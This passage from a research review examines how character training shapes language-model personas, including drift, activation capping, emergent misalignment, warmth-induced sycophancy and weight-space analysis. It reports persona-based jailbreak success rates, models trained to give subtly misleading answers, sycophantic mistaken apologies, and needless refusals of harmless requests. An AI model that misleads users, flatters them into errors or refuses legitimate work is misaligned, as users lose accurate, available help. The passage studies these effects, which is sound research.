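A model can also lose its character without being told to drop it. If the assistant's earlier replies in a conversation are plain and earnest, the most likely next reply is in the same style. Maiya and colleagues tested this by having the original model, without persona training, write the first reply. The user then said "Tell me more", and a copy trained on a persona wrote the second reply. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second reply, averaged over all eleven personas.

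| F1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Even the copies trained only with DPO usually stayed in character, but the full training more than halved every model's gap to a perfect score. For Llama, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.05.

Maiya and colleagues credit the introspective data, but the format of that data may matter as much as its content. The DPO examples stop after one reply, so character training gave those copies no practice at being sarcastic or poetic later in a conversation. The self-conversations in the second stage run for ten turns, and might have helped regardless of what the two copies discussed. Training a third group on ten-turn conversations that were in character but contained no self-reflection would distinguish between the two explanations.

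The pressure in this test is also mild. The trained copy has to recover from only one plain reply, and the user's follow-up is friendly.

### Long conversations

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues followed characters for more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat. They used system prompts to have seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. In others, the user made ordinary requests from real chats, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each, so they could see how the character changed without the questions becoming part of the conversation.

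The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and the default persona returned. The models got worse at reproducing the characters' knowledge and style and at avoiding remarks such as "as a language model", especially when the user was making ordinary requests. On a Big Five questionnaire, their scores moved away from their character's profile and towards the scores of the same model with no persona. At first, the models with personas were also more willing than the plain models to help with harmful requests, but they refused more often as the conversations went on, which brought them closer to the plain models.

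The system prompt describing the character was always available to the models, because even the longest conversations took up no more than about three-quarters of the text a model could process at once. I suspect the models' own replies gradually had the same effect as the single reply that Maiya and colleagues used. A model playing a vampire probably explains how to make shortbread in a fairly ordinary voice, and that reply becomes part of the text it continues. A character trained into the weights should have an advantage, because the adapter acts as strongly in round 100 as in round 1. But a trained copy also has to continue its own earlier replies, so it could drift in the same way.

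The default persona drifts as well, even though it's trained into the weights. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users talking to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. After each reply, they measured the model's position on the Assistant Axis, the line in its activations that runs from the average role to the default persona. All three models drifted away from the default in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user, but stayed close to it in coding and writing tasks.

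These results look more like a reaction to what the user has just said than the buildup of small changes that "drift" suggests. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Models moved away from the default after messages such as emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular author's voice, and demands that the model reflect on its own workings. Technical questions and requests for well-defined tasks kept models near the default. If the latest message matters that much, asking for a checklist should bring a model most of the way back, even late in a troubled conversation.

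A model is more likely to give harmful answers when it moves away from its default persona, though the move isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play each of their 275 roles, then asked it a harmful question in the next turn. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the default, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default persona but the demon gave more harmful answers.

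To hold a model near its default, Lu and colleagues use activation capping. At several layers, they replace the activations $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position on it that they allow. Take $v$ to have length 1. If $\tau$ is 5 and the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and moves the model up to 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering pushes all the time, whereas capping pushes only when the model has strayed.

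Persona-based jailbreaks are prompts that give the model a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping cut harmful replies to these jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. That's a large improvement, but the jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 88% of the time, so a cut of that size still leaves rates of about 26% to 35%. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layers and the threshold using the same tests they report, which would somewhat inflate the result.

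A cap built around the default persona would probably be no use for a sarcastic assistant. In Llama, "sarcastic" and "flippant" were among the traits least similar to the default, so the cap would push against the character the developer had trained. Each trained character would need its own axis and threshold.

Baines and colleagues compared the main methods directly in *Persona Cartography*. They tried to lower the openness of Llama 3.1 8B and keep it low for 15 turns, because they guessed that openness is related to a model's willingness to role-play. Without intervention, openness varied a lot. A system prompt lowered it at first, but it drifted back to its original level. An adapter and activation capping each lowered it and kept it steady throughout.

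This agrees with the other results, but the test was small, with two runs of ten conversations for each setting. The researchers also didn't match the methods' starting levels, and a model that has been pushed hard may look steadier because it's near the bottom of the scale. They tracked a single trait, so the test doesn't show whether a whole character, such as the loving assistant, would last.

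### Training the model on something else

The insecure-code experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss are the original case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, studied how such training affects a model's general ability to play characters. They trained one copy of each of four large models on insecure code and another on a matching set of secure code. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence.

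| Model | Alignment: original | Secure code | Insecure code | Coherence: original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

The researchers then had every copy play 100 characters, one of them a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, and rated each of them ten times. A model that plays the tour guide consistently should give nearly the same rating every time. Costa and Vicente took the standard deviation of the repeated ratings, averaged it over all characters and statements, and defined robustness as

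$$R = \frac{1}{\text{average standard deviation}}.$$

After training on insecure code, $R$ fell by 75% on average, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in the spread of the ratings. But it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, about a 2.5-fold increase in spread. Most of the instability therefore also appeared with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless code.

The harmful data made the changes larger. When ratings varied after training on secure code, they usually differed by a single point. After insecure code, they more often differed by two or more. In GPT-4o, 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement had ratings at least four points apart after insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none in the original model. The characters also became more extreme. The share of ratings that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% in the original GPT-4o to 48% after secure code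 and 73% after insecure code.

Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training can damage the mechanism a model uses to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They offer some evidence that emergent misalignment involves more than the usual explanation, which is that training selects a darker character and leaves this mechanism intact. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated caring and fairness as unimportant. Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when given no character to play, so they don't closely resemble a model playing a villain.

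Broader damage from training could also explain some of the instability. Qwen3 lost no detectable general knowledge after either kind of training, but its coherence on open-ended questions roughly halved after both. A model that writes incoherently will probably be inconsistent in any role. GPT-4o provides clearer evidence, because it stayed coherent and still became much less consistent. On a Big Five questionnaire, its $R$ fell by 77% after training on insecure code and 57% after training on secure code, close to the averages above. It also made no mistakes in a simple task that used the same answer format, so it could still follow the instructions.

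The researchers also looked for the collapse in Qwen3's activations. They measured the effective number of directions along which 1,000 characters differed. In the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point. Each version was trained only once, so this is weak evidence of a collapse.

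All of the characters in this study came from prompts, but the default persona is a trained character, and the table shows how stable it was. For the two Qwen models, the researchers used rank-32 adapters, half the rank that Maiya and colleagues used, and made one pass through the data. With insecure code, that was enough to lower both models' alignment scores by more than 30 points.

### Training for correct answers

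A developer who has trained a character into a model may also want to improve the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common method. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program doesn't check the style of an answer, so this training might seem harmless to the character.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, explain why it may not be. Suppose a model can write its solution in various styles. In their simplified account, training changes the probability of each style $s$ on a problem $x$ to be proportional to

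$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\left[1 + \left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)\mu(s, x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the probability of the style before training, and $\mu(s, x)$ is how often the starting model solves the problem when it writes in that style. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose a model writes like a child half the time and plainly the other half, and solves 10% of the problems in the childlike style and 60% in the plain one. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 11, the term in brackets is 2 for the childlike style and 7 for the plain one. After training, the model writes like a child only 22% of the time, even though the training didn't penalise that style directly.

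They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on harder problems under the least and most helpful of 16 prompted personas, then a score for staying in character on a separate role-playing test.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Supervised, on worked solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 2.53 |
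| Reinforcement learning | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with random personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Oh and colleagues call a model robust if its accuracy hardly depends on the persona. A model can achieve this by ignoring the persona altogether, so robustness in this sense is nearly the opposite of a persona that holds. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy and slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between personas, but the model also became a little worse at staying in character.

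The drop from 3.19 to 3.06 is small, and it comes from a single model with eight billion weights. Plain supervised training on worked solutions did far more harm to role-play, so reinforcement learning was the gentler of the two. The remedy in the last row is to put a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt of every training problem. The model then has to find correct answers while in character, and it ended up better at both than it was at the start. (Supervised training on solutions rewritten in each persona's voice also raised the character score, to 3.31, but lowered average accuracy.)

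The formula also suggests that an assistant with sarcasm trained into its weights should keep it if it is as good at arithmetic as a plain assistant, because both styles would have the same $\mu$. The remorseful assistant might be less likely to keep its character if its self-doubt leads it to abandon correct answers. Oh and colleagues worked only with prompted personas, so their results don't test these predictions.

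### Removing a persona from the weights

Training a new default character into a model doesn't delete the other characters it can play. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to delete characters as well. They aimed to change the weights so that a model could hardly play a given persona even when instructed to in the system prompt, though it might still be able to describe the persona. They worked with six models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil.

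Methods designed to make models forget facts often failed to remove a character. One made Llama much less likely to reproduce particular impolite replies, but Llama wrote different impolite replies instead. Two others wrecked the model's writing, even though they scored about 75 out of 100 for forgetting. The judge could make sense of only 19 of the model's 250 replies in one case and three in the other. Training against specific sentences doesn't remove a character, because the model can express it in many other ways.

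Li and colleagues therefore targeted what the replies had in common. They had the model answer the same questions in the unwanted persona and in an opposite, desirable one, and found the direction in its activations that separated the two. They then trained the weights so that a prompt asking for the unwanted persona would produce activations more like those for the desirable one. This suppressed the personas much more consistently, and the model usually still wrote well, but its general abilities declined somewhat.

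The suppression wasn't complete, and a persistent user could evidently still bring out some of the sycophancy. The researchers had another model rewrite the request five times, using the earlier prompts and replies to improve each attempt. The sycophantic persona's forgetting score was 99.5 under the ordinary prompts but 75.5 for the strongest of the five attempts. The hallucinating persona's score fell from 90.5 to 70.5, while the other three stayed above 90. Anyone with an open-weight model can also retrain it, which is probably a harder test than rewording a prompt.

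If direct attempts to remove a persona leave part of it behind, as these results suggest, then training Llama to be sarcastic without also trying to remove its old helpful assistant persona has very likely left most of that persona in place.

### A new default, or a more stable one?

These results may mean that training produces a settled character, because the trained copies kept their manner under instructions and after plain earlier replies, where prompted characters often lost theirs. Or they may mean that character in these models is never very settled, because with only one small adapter and about 14 million tokens of text, Maiya and colleagues replaced a persona that a company had used its entire post-training to build.

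I think the second reading is closer to the truth, mainly because the instructions told the model to stop role-playing and respond naturally. Given the same instructions, the original Llama will respond as the helpful assistant, and nobody would take this as a sign of unusual depth. The sarcastic copy's success on this test shows that sarcasm has become the default, but not that it is harder to dislodge than the old default, which jailbreaks, emotional conversations and small amounts of training could dislodge.

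A fair comparison would put the same pressure on the original Llama and the sarcastic copy. Researchers could tell both to play a pirate and see which returns to its default sooner. They could also train both on the same secure code and measure how much each one's character changes. Prompts would probably reveal little difference between them, since each model's weights favour its own default.

Further training might well reveal a difference between the sarcastic character and the original helpful one, because the original has far more training behind it and is probably still there. Someone could train the sarcastic copy on ordinary helpful replies and count how many it takes to remove the sarcasm. If a few dozen replies are enough, when installing the sarcasm took thousands, the adapter had only covered up the helpful assistant. If removing it also takes thousands, the sarcastic character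 is as firmly established as a character of this kind can be, though no more firmly than the one it replaced.

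## Checking what else changed

Training a model to be sarcastic might also make it worse at science questions, more willing to help with something harmful, or quicker to apologise. A test of sarcasm would miss these changes, so researchers also have to test things unrelated to the label. The insecure-code experiments showed that training can change behaviour that has little to do with the training data.

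### Scores on standard tests

Maiya and colleagues gave five multiple-choice tests to the original models and to the flourishing, loving and misaligned copies. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ARC Challenge has school science questions, and MMLU has questions from many academic subjects. In WinoGrande, the model has to work out what a word in a sentence refers to, and in HellaSwag, pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

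| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
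| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Flourishing | 44.5 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Misaligned | 35.8 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

The standard errors are between 3.1 and 3.6 points for MMLU, 0.5 for HellaSwag, and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the other three tests.

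The misaligned persona lowered benchmark scores the most. In Llama, it reduced MMLU from 67.4 to 53.9, TruthfulQA from 45.9 to 34.1 and ARC Challenge from 59.2 to 41.9. Maiya and colleagues think the model may be following its constitution, because one of the constitution's statements describes plausible advice that "may ultimately mislead, cause difficulty, or produce negative outcomes". The teacher followed this statement even when answering ordinary questions from LIMA, so the students learned from many subtly wrong replies. Llama's smaller losses on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, about four points each, fit this explanation because those benchmarks depend less on remembered facts.

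The explanation leaves open whether the misaligned copies lost knowledge or merely learned to favour wrong answers. Qwen's misaligned copy seems to have learned to favour wrong answers, since it lost 19.1 points on TruthfulQA but only 0.6 on MMLU, and so could still recognise correct facts in most subjects. Llama's misaligned copy lost a lot on both tests, which fits either possibility. Asking it to predict how an honest expert would answer might show which is right, since a model that still has the knowledge should do better under that instruction.

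Maiya and colleagues conclude that the misaligned persona caused the only notable changes. But Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing constitution and to 47.4 with the loving one. If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.2^2} \approx 1.7$$

so both falls are about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. Llama's losses were smaller, but the flourishing and loving copies scored below the original on all five tests, by about two points on average. "Little to no effect" is a fair description of Gemma's MMLU scores, but not of Qwen's truthfulness.

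Qwen also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande with the flourishing and loving constitutions, and nearly eight with the misaligned one. Three such different personalities had much the same effect, so personality is unlikely to be the cause. The gains more probably came from the training procedure, or from the original Qwen having trouble with the test's format. Similarly, all three Qwen copies lost at least 6.8 points on TruthfulQA, so the procedure may also account for about seven of the 19 points that the misaligned copy lost.

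These tests covered only three of the eleven personas. The impulsive assistant, which jumps to conclusions, and the remorseful one, which plays down its own skills, seem more likely to lose accuracy than the flourishing one. Maiya and colleagues call their evaluation initial and suggest adding programming, creative writing and tasks that require a model to act over several steps. *Persona Cartography* reports that its Big Five adapters also preserved performance on standard tests at moderate scales, though performance fell when the combined scales were too large.

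### Errors that appear only in conversation

The scoring program for these five tests uses the probability that a model gives to each answer option. The model never writes a reply, so its manner is unlikely to affect the score. In a real conversation, a user may be upset or may already have stated a wrong answer, and a new personality may change how the model responds.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to make the replies sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies. The original and warm models answered, in their own words, questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

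The warm copies gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. Yet on MMLU and a test of school mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have found nothing wrong with those four. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

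The warm replies were also shorter, and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length, and the average increase in errors fell only to 7.0 points.

Maiya and colleagues' loving models are obvious candidates for the same tests, since their constitution also calls for validating people's feelings. They might do better, because they were trained on preferences, while Ibrahim and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning. Warmth doesn't explain Qwen's lower TruthfulQA scores very well, though, because the flourishing assistant, which tells people hard truths, lost almost as much as the loving one.

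### Coherence

A model can keep its knowledge and still write badly. In Maiya and colleagues' coherence test, GLM compared pairs of replies for coherence, also taking into account the character that both were supposed to express. The table shows how often it preferred the fully trained copy's reply, averaged over all eleven personas, with standard errors.

| Trained copy compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
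|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| Activation steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |

Gemma's lead over prompting is only about one standard error, so the trained copies may have no real advantage there.

Steering sometimes produced text that was hard to read. When a user suggested that vaccines were mostly a way for doctors to make money, the steered sarcastic Llama replied in capital letters and joined dozens of words with hyphens. The trained copy sarcastically congratulated the user on their deep internet research and pointed out that doctors generally get paid whether or not people get vaccinated. Maiya and colleagues suspect that steering forces a model to produce words that would normally be improbable, whereas training changes which words are probable.

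The comparison doesn't show whether training made the models less coherent than the original assistant, because both replies in every pair came from a model playing a character. To measure any loss of coherence, GLM would have to compare replies from the trained copies with replies from the original model and judge coherence alone, ignoring character. Even that would be difficult for some personas. The impulsive assistant is supposed to jump between ideas, so an incoherent reply can be perfectly in character.

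### Harmful requests and needless refusals

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues tested safety by applying their Big Five adapters to Llama 3.1 8B and giving it requests that it should refuse. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more of them. Training could have pushed the model either way, because the constitution's definition of agreeableness included trust and compliance, which could make refusal less likely, as well as altruism and concern for others, which could make it more likely. Concern for others seems to have had the stronger effect, which is one reason why "agreeable" is a misleading name for what the adapter does.

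A second test mixed disguised harmful requests with harmless ones. Raising agreeableness made the model comply with fewer of the harmful requests but also refuse more of the harmless ones. No single adapter reduced harmful compliance while keeping needless refusals low. An adapter that only makes a model more cautious will increase refusals of both kinds of request. To avoid this, it has to help the model tell them apart.

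Raising conscientiousness alone made little difference. But when Baines and colleagues combined it with higher agreeableness, harmful compliance fell and needless refusals hardly increased. They consider this their most important result on jailbreaks, and it suggests that developers can look for a safer character by trying different combinations of traits.

It's less certain that conscientiousness was responsible. The researchers also changed the scales of the two adapters in the mixture, and a weaker agreeableness adapter would cause fewer needless refusals even without conscientiousness. A fair test would reduce the strength of the agreeableness adapter until it allowed as much harmful compliance as the mixture did. If it still caused more needless refusals than the mixture, conscientiousness would be responsible for the difference. The same control over traits can make a model less safe,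 as Baines and colleagues acknowledge, though anyone with an open-weight model can already train it directly to comply.

Making a model friendlier doesn't have to affect its refusals. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did. The researchers made refusals one of six equally common types of conversation in the training data, so the models were trained on many warm refusals. The result could be different if the training data contained few refusals, or only cold ones.

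### Frustration on impossible tasks

For neuroticism, Baines and colleagues used a test that had already exposed a problem in a released model. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, and an incoherent breakdown scored 9 or 10. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, came within one point of Claude's rating for 78% of a sample of replies.

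Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of the eight-turn conversations. Every model in the study outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did so in less than 1%. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a single-question test would have missed most of the problem. Soligo and colleagues traced it to post-training, which made Gemma more easily frustrated than its base model but made Qwen and OLMo, another open-weight family, less so.

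When Baines and colleagues ran the eight-turn version with their adapters, the neuroticism amplifier raised both Gemma's average frustration and its share of highly frustrated replies, and the suppressor lowered both. But the control adapter also changed Gemma's frustration, so neuroticism doesn't explain all of the difference between the original model and an adapted one.

A developer who only wants a calmer Gemma may not need a personality adapter. Soligo and colleagues trained the model with DPO on just 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same puzzle. Across all their tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. *Gemma Needs Therapy*, a conference version of the study, reports 24.7% and 0.6%, so the exact rates are uncertain. The model was also calmer on questions that weren't puzzles, and it did no worse on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning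 and emotional understanding. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies didn't reduce frustration.

The researchers looked for problems that the main test could not detect. They started the DPO-trained model partway through a reply that was already extremely frustrated, and 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. Training had made such episodes rare without teaching the model to recover from one. The researchers also considered whether the model had only learned to hide its frustration. Its middle layers showed fewer signs of negative emotion, even when processing highly frustrated text, which suggests that the training changed more than the model's wording.

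How much this matters depends on the model. *failing to ragebait the new gemma* reports that Gemma 4 doesn't seem to get as frustrated as its predecessor in the same kind of test. A neuroticism suppressor would have less to improve in Gemma 4, so someone evaluating it there might wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

### What the training procedure changes by itself

The control adapter had its most striking effect on mistaken apologies. In this test, a user objects to something Llama got right, and the researchers count how often the model apologises anyway. Baines and colleagues found that the agreeableness amplifier changed this rate, as its label suggests, but the control adapter changed it almost as much.

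An invented example shows how this affects the conclusions. Suppose four versions of a model each face 200 mistaken objections.

| Version (invented figures) | Mistaken apologies | Change from original | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | | −24 |
| Control adapter | 44% | +24 | |
| Agreeableness amplifier | 50% | +30 | +6 |
| Agreeableness suppressor | 36% | +16 | −8 |

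With only the original model for comparison, an experimenter would report that the amplifier added 30 points, and might announce that agreeableness makes models apologise. The control breaks this figure into two parts:

$$\underbrace{50 - 20}_{30} = \underbrace{(44 - 20)}_{24,\ \text{procedure}} + \underbrace{(50 - 44)}_{6,\ \text{trait}}$$

Four-fifths of the increase would have happened whatever trait the researchers had chosen. Comparing the suppressor only with the original model is even more misleading, because it seems to show that making a model less agreeable makes it apologise more, which would be hard to explain. The suppressor reduces apologies when compared with the control, as its label would suggest.

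The smaller effects are also harder to establish. With 200 objections per version, a difference of 30 points has a standard error of about 4.5, so it's clearly real. The six-point difference from the control has a standard error of about 5 and could easily be due to chance. Reducing that standard error to 3 points would take about 550 objections per version. Training results also vary from run to run, so several control adapters would be better than one.

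The comparison still has to include the original model, because the difference from the control estimates only the trait's effect, and users will notice the total change. If the amplifier in the example had scored 44%, it would have matched the control exactly, and an experimenter who compared it only with the control would report no effect. Users would still get more than twice as many mistaken apologies as they did from the original model.

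Subtracting the control's effect assumes that the procedure does the same thing to every adapter, and that the control has no personality of its own. The second assumption is doubtful, since the control may have learned evenness as a trait. The same difficulty arises in the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, who, as a control for warmth, trained three models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Depending on the model and the conditions, the cold copies' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning itself didn't cause the warm models' mistakes. But cold training made Llama 3.1 70B slightly more accurate, so comparing its warm copy with its cold one would exaggerate the harm that warmth does.

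Another possible control is a model trained on ordinary material. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a reviewer criticises a study of personality traits in weights for comparing its trait directions only with random ones, and asks for a control fine-tuned on general instruction data. Such a model would show what almost any further training does. If it also apologised too much, neither the constitution nor the introspective writing would be the cause. If it didn't, something in character training itself must be making models give way.

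*Persona Cartography* lists sycophancy among the behaviours that agreeableness affects. The apology test only weakly supports this for the amplifier, because an adapter with no target trait produced most of the same effect. Training any personality into Llama may affect its readiness to apologise for correct answers more than the choice of personality does.

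## What the weight changes show about how traits are stored

The control adapter has no target trait but still makes Llama apologise more, so part of the weight change from character training must be unrelated to the label. Researchers can look for that part in an open-weight model by comparing the weight changes number by number.

### Comparing two weight changes

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues combined all of an adapter's corrections into one list, which has about eight billion numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. They could then treat each list as a point. The original model is the point where every number is zero, and each adapter lies at some distance and in some direction from it.

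Cosine similarity measures whether two such lists, $a$ and $b$, point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. The cosine is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular lists and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

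In a model with only three weights, a neuroticism amplifier might change them by (3, −1, 2), in thousandths, and a suppressor by (−2, 2, −1). Multiplying the two changes weight by weight gives −6, −2 and −2, which add up to −10. The cosine is this sum divided by the product of the two lengths, about 3.74 and 3, so it is −10/11.2, or about −0.89, and the changes are nearly opposite. An openness amplifier of (1, 3, 0) would have a cosine of 0 with the neuroticism amplifier. Multiplying an adapter by a positive scale doesn't affect its cosines, because every entry changes by the same factor.

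The 134-adapter project gets the same answer without writing out the long lists, as *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* explains. For two corrections $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ to the same matrix,

$$a\cdot b=\operatorname{tr}\left[(B_1^\top B_2)(A_2A_1^\top)\right]$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. At rank 64, each bracket is a table of only 64 by 64 numbers.

### Amplifiers, suppressors and eleven points

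For all five traits, Baines and colleagues found a negative cosine between the amplifier and its suppressor. The trait must therefore have outweighed whatever the procedure does to both. Like the lessons behind them, the two weight changes can be written as $t+g$ and $-t+g$, with a trait part and a common part. If those parts are perpendicular, the cosine is

$$\frac{\|g\|^2-\|t\|^2}{\|g\|^2+\|t\|^2}.$$

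This is negative only if the trait's part is the longer one. If it's twice as long, the cosine is −0.6.

Some pairs of adapters for different traits had high cosines. The common part can't easily explain this, because it should affect all pairs about equally. In the example, it would give every pair of unrelated traits a cosine of 0.2. So some of the traits probably overlap as trained. Baines and colleagues suggest that the teacher may associate two traits when it writes its replies, and that the student may do the same when it writes about itself. The Big Five aren't fully independent in people either.

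The researchers also ran a principal component analysis on 11 points, the ten adapters and the original model. This method finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then repeats the search, with each new line at right angles to the earlier ones. Along each of the first four lines, amplifiers and their suppressors lay on opposite sides of the original model. The tenth and last line separated the original from all ten adapters.

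This adds little to the cosines. Five pairs of roughly opposite points will be most spread out along lines that run between the members of a pair. As long as the ten lists are linearly independent, there is also always some direction along which all ten adapters have the same nonzero value and the original model has zero. Baines and colleagues hoped that the tenth line was a by-product of the procedure that they could remove to get cleaner adapters. When they shifted the adapters along it, the adapters lost their traits.

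Their result on rank is more informative. The adapters still shifted their traits strongly at rank 1, which leaves them one pattern per matrix. (The researchers seem to have compressed adapters that they had trained at rank 64, since they list training directly at low rank as an open question.)

A trait therefore needs little room in any one matrix, but each adapted matrix has its own pattern, so the trait isn't a single direction in the model. Each adapter in the 134-adapter project changes 248 matrices. *Weight-space geometry*, the project's index of results, describes a test that used the change to one matrix at a time to identify which of five personality factors a trait belonged to. It was right 64% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Using all 248 matrices raised this only to 76%, so many of them must carry much the same information.

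### What recurs when training starts again

With 134 adapters there are 8,911 pairs to compare, against 45 with ten. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, the project's unreviewed draft, reports a cosine similarity of +0.24 between adapters for adjectives at the same pole of a factor and −0.08 between adapters for adjectives at opposite poles. The control adapters trained on half-swapped pairs showed no such pattern. The mislabelled adapters showed a rich pattern that matched their training data rather than their names. The pattern therefore appears only when the trained preference is consistent, and the content of that preference determines an adapter's position in weight space.

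To test whether the pattern depended on the random starting values, the researchers retrained 40 of the traits on the same data from a second random start. The old and new adapters for the same trait had a cosine similarity of only 0.018. A low figure is almost inevitable with LoRA, because each adapter's $A$ matrix starts as 64 random patterns in a space of 2,560 dimensions and barely moves during the first training stage. The adapter can therefore respond only to combinations of those patterns, and two random sets of this size overlap by only about 2.5% (64/2,560).

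The arrangement of the traits relative to one another did recur. For each pair of traits, the project compared the cosine between two adapters from the same run with the cosine between one adapter from each run. Across pairs, the two cosines had a correlation of 0.9966. Each of the 40 retrained adapters was also closest to its own original among the 134.

A correlation this high is less surprising when both runs use identical data. Changing the training objective while keeping the same random start gave a lower correlation, 0.954, so the objective seems to matter more than the random start. The data may even account for most of how the traits are arranged relative to each other. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, which covers the project's earlier round, summarises its deciding test as "weights do not beat text". If the teacher writes similar replies for "kind" and "warm", the two adapters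 will come out similar almost regardless of how the student represents kindness. Ruling this out would require training the same traits on replies from a different teacher, with newly written constitutions.

The project also went from the weights back to the data. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $q$, the researchers calculated

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log p_{\theta+\epsilon u}(y\mid q)\right|_{\epsilon=0}$$

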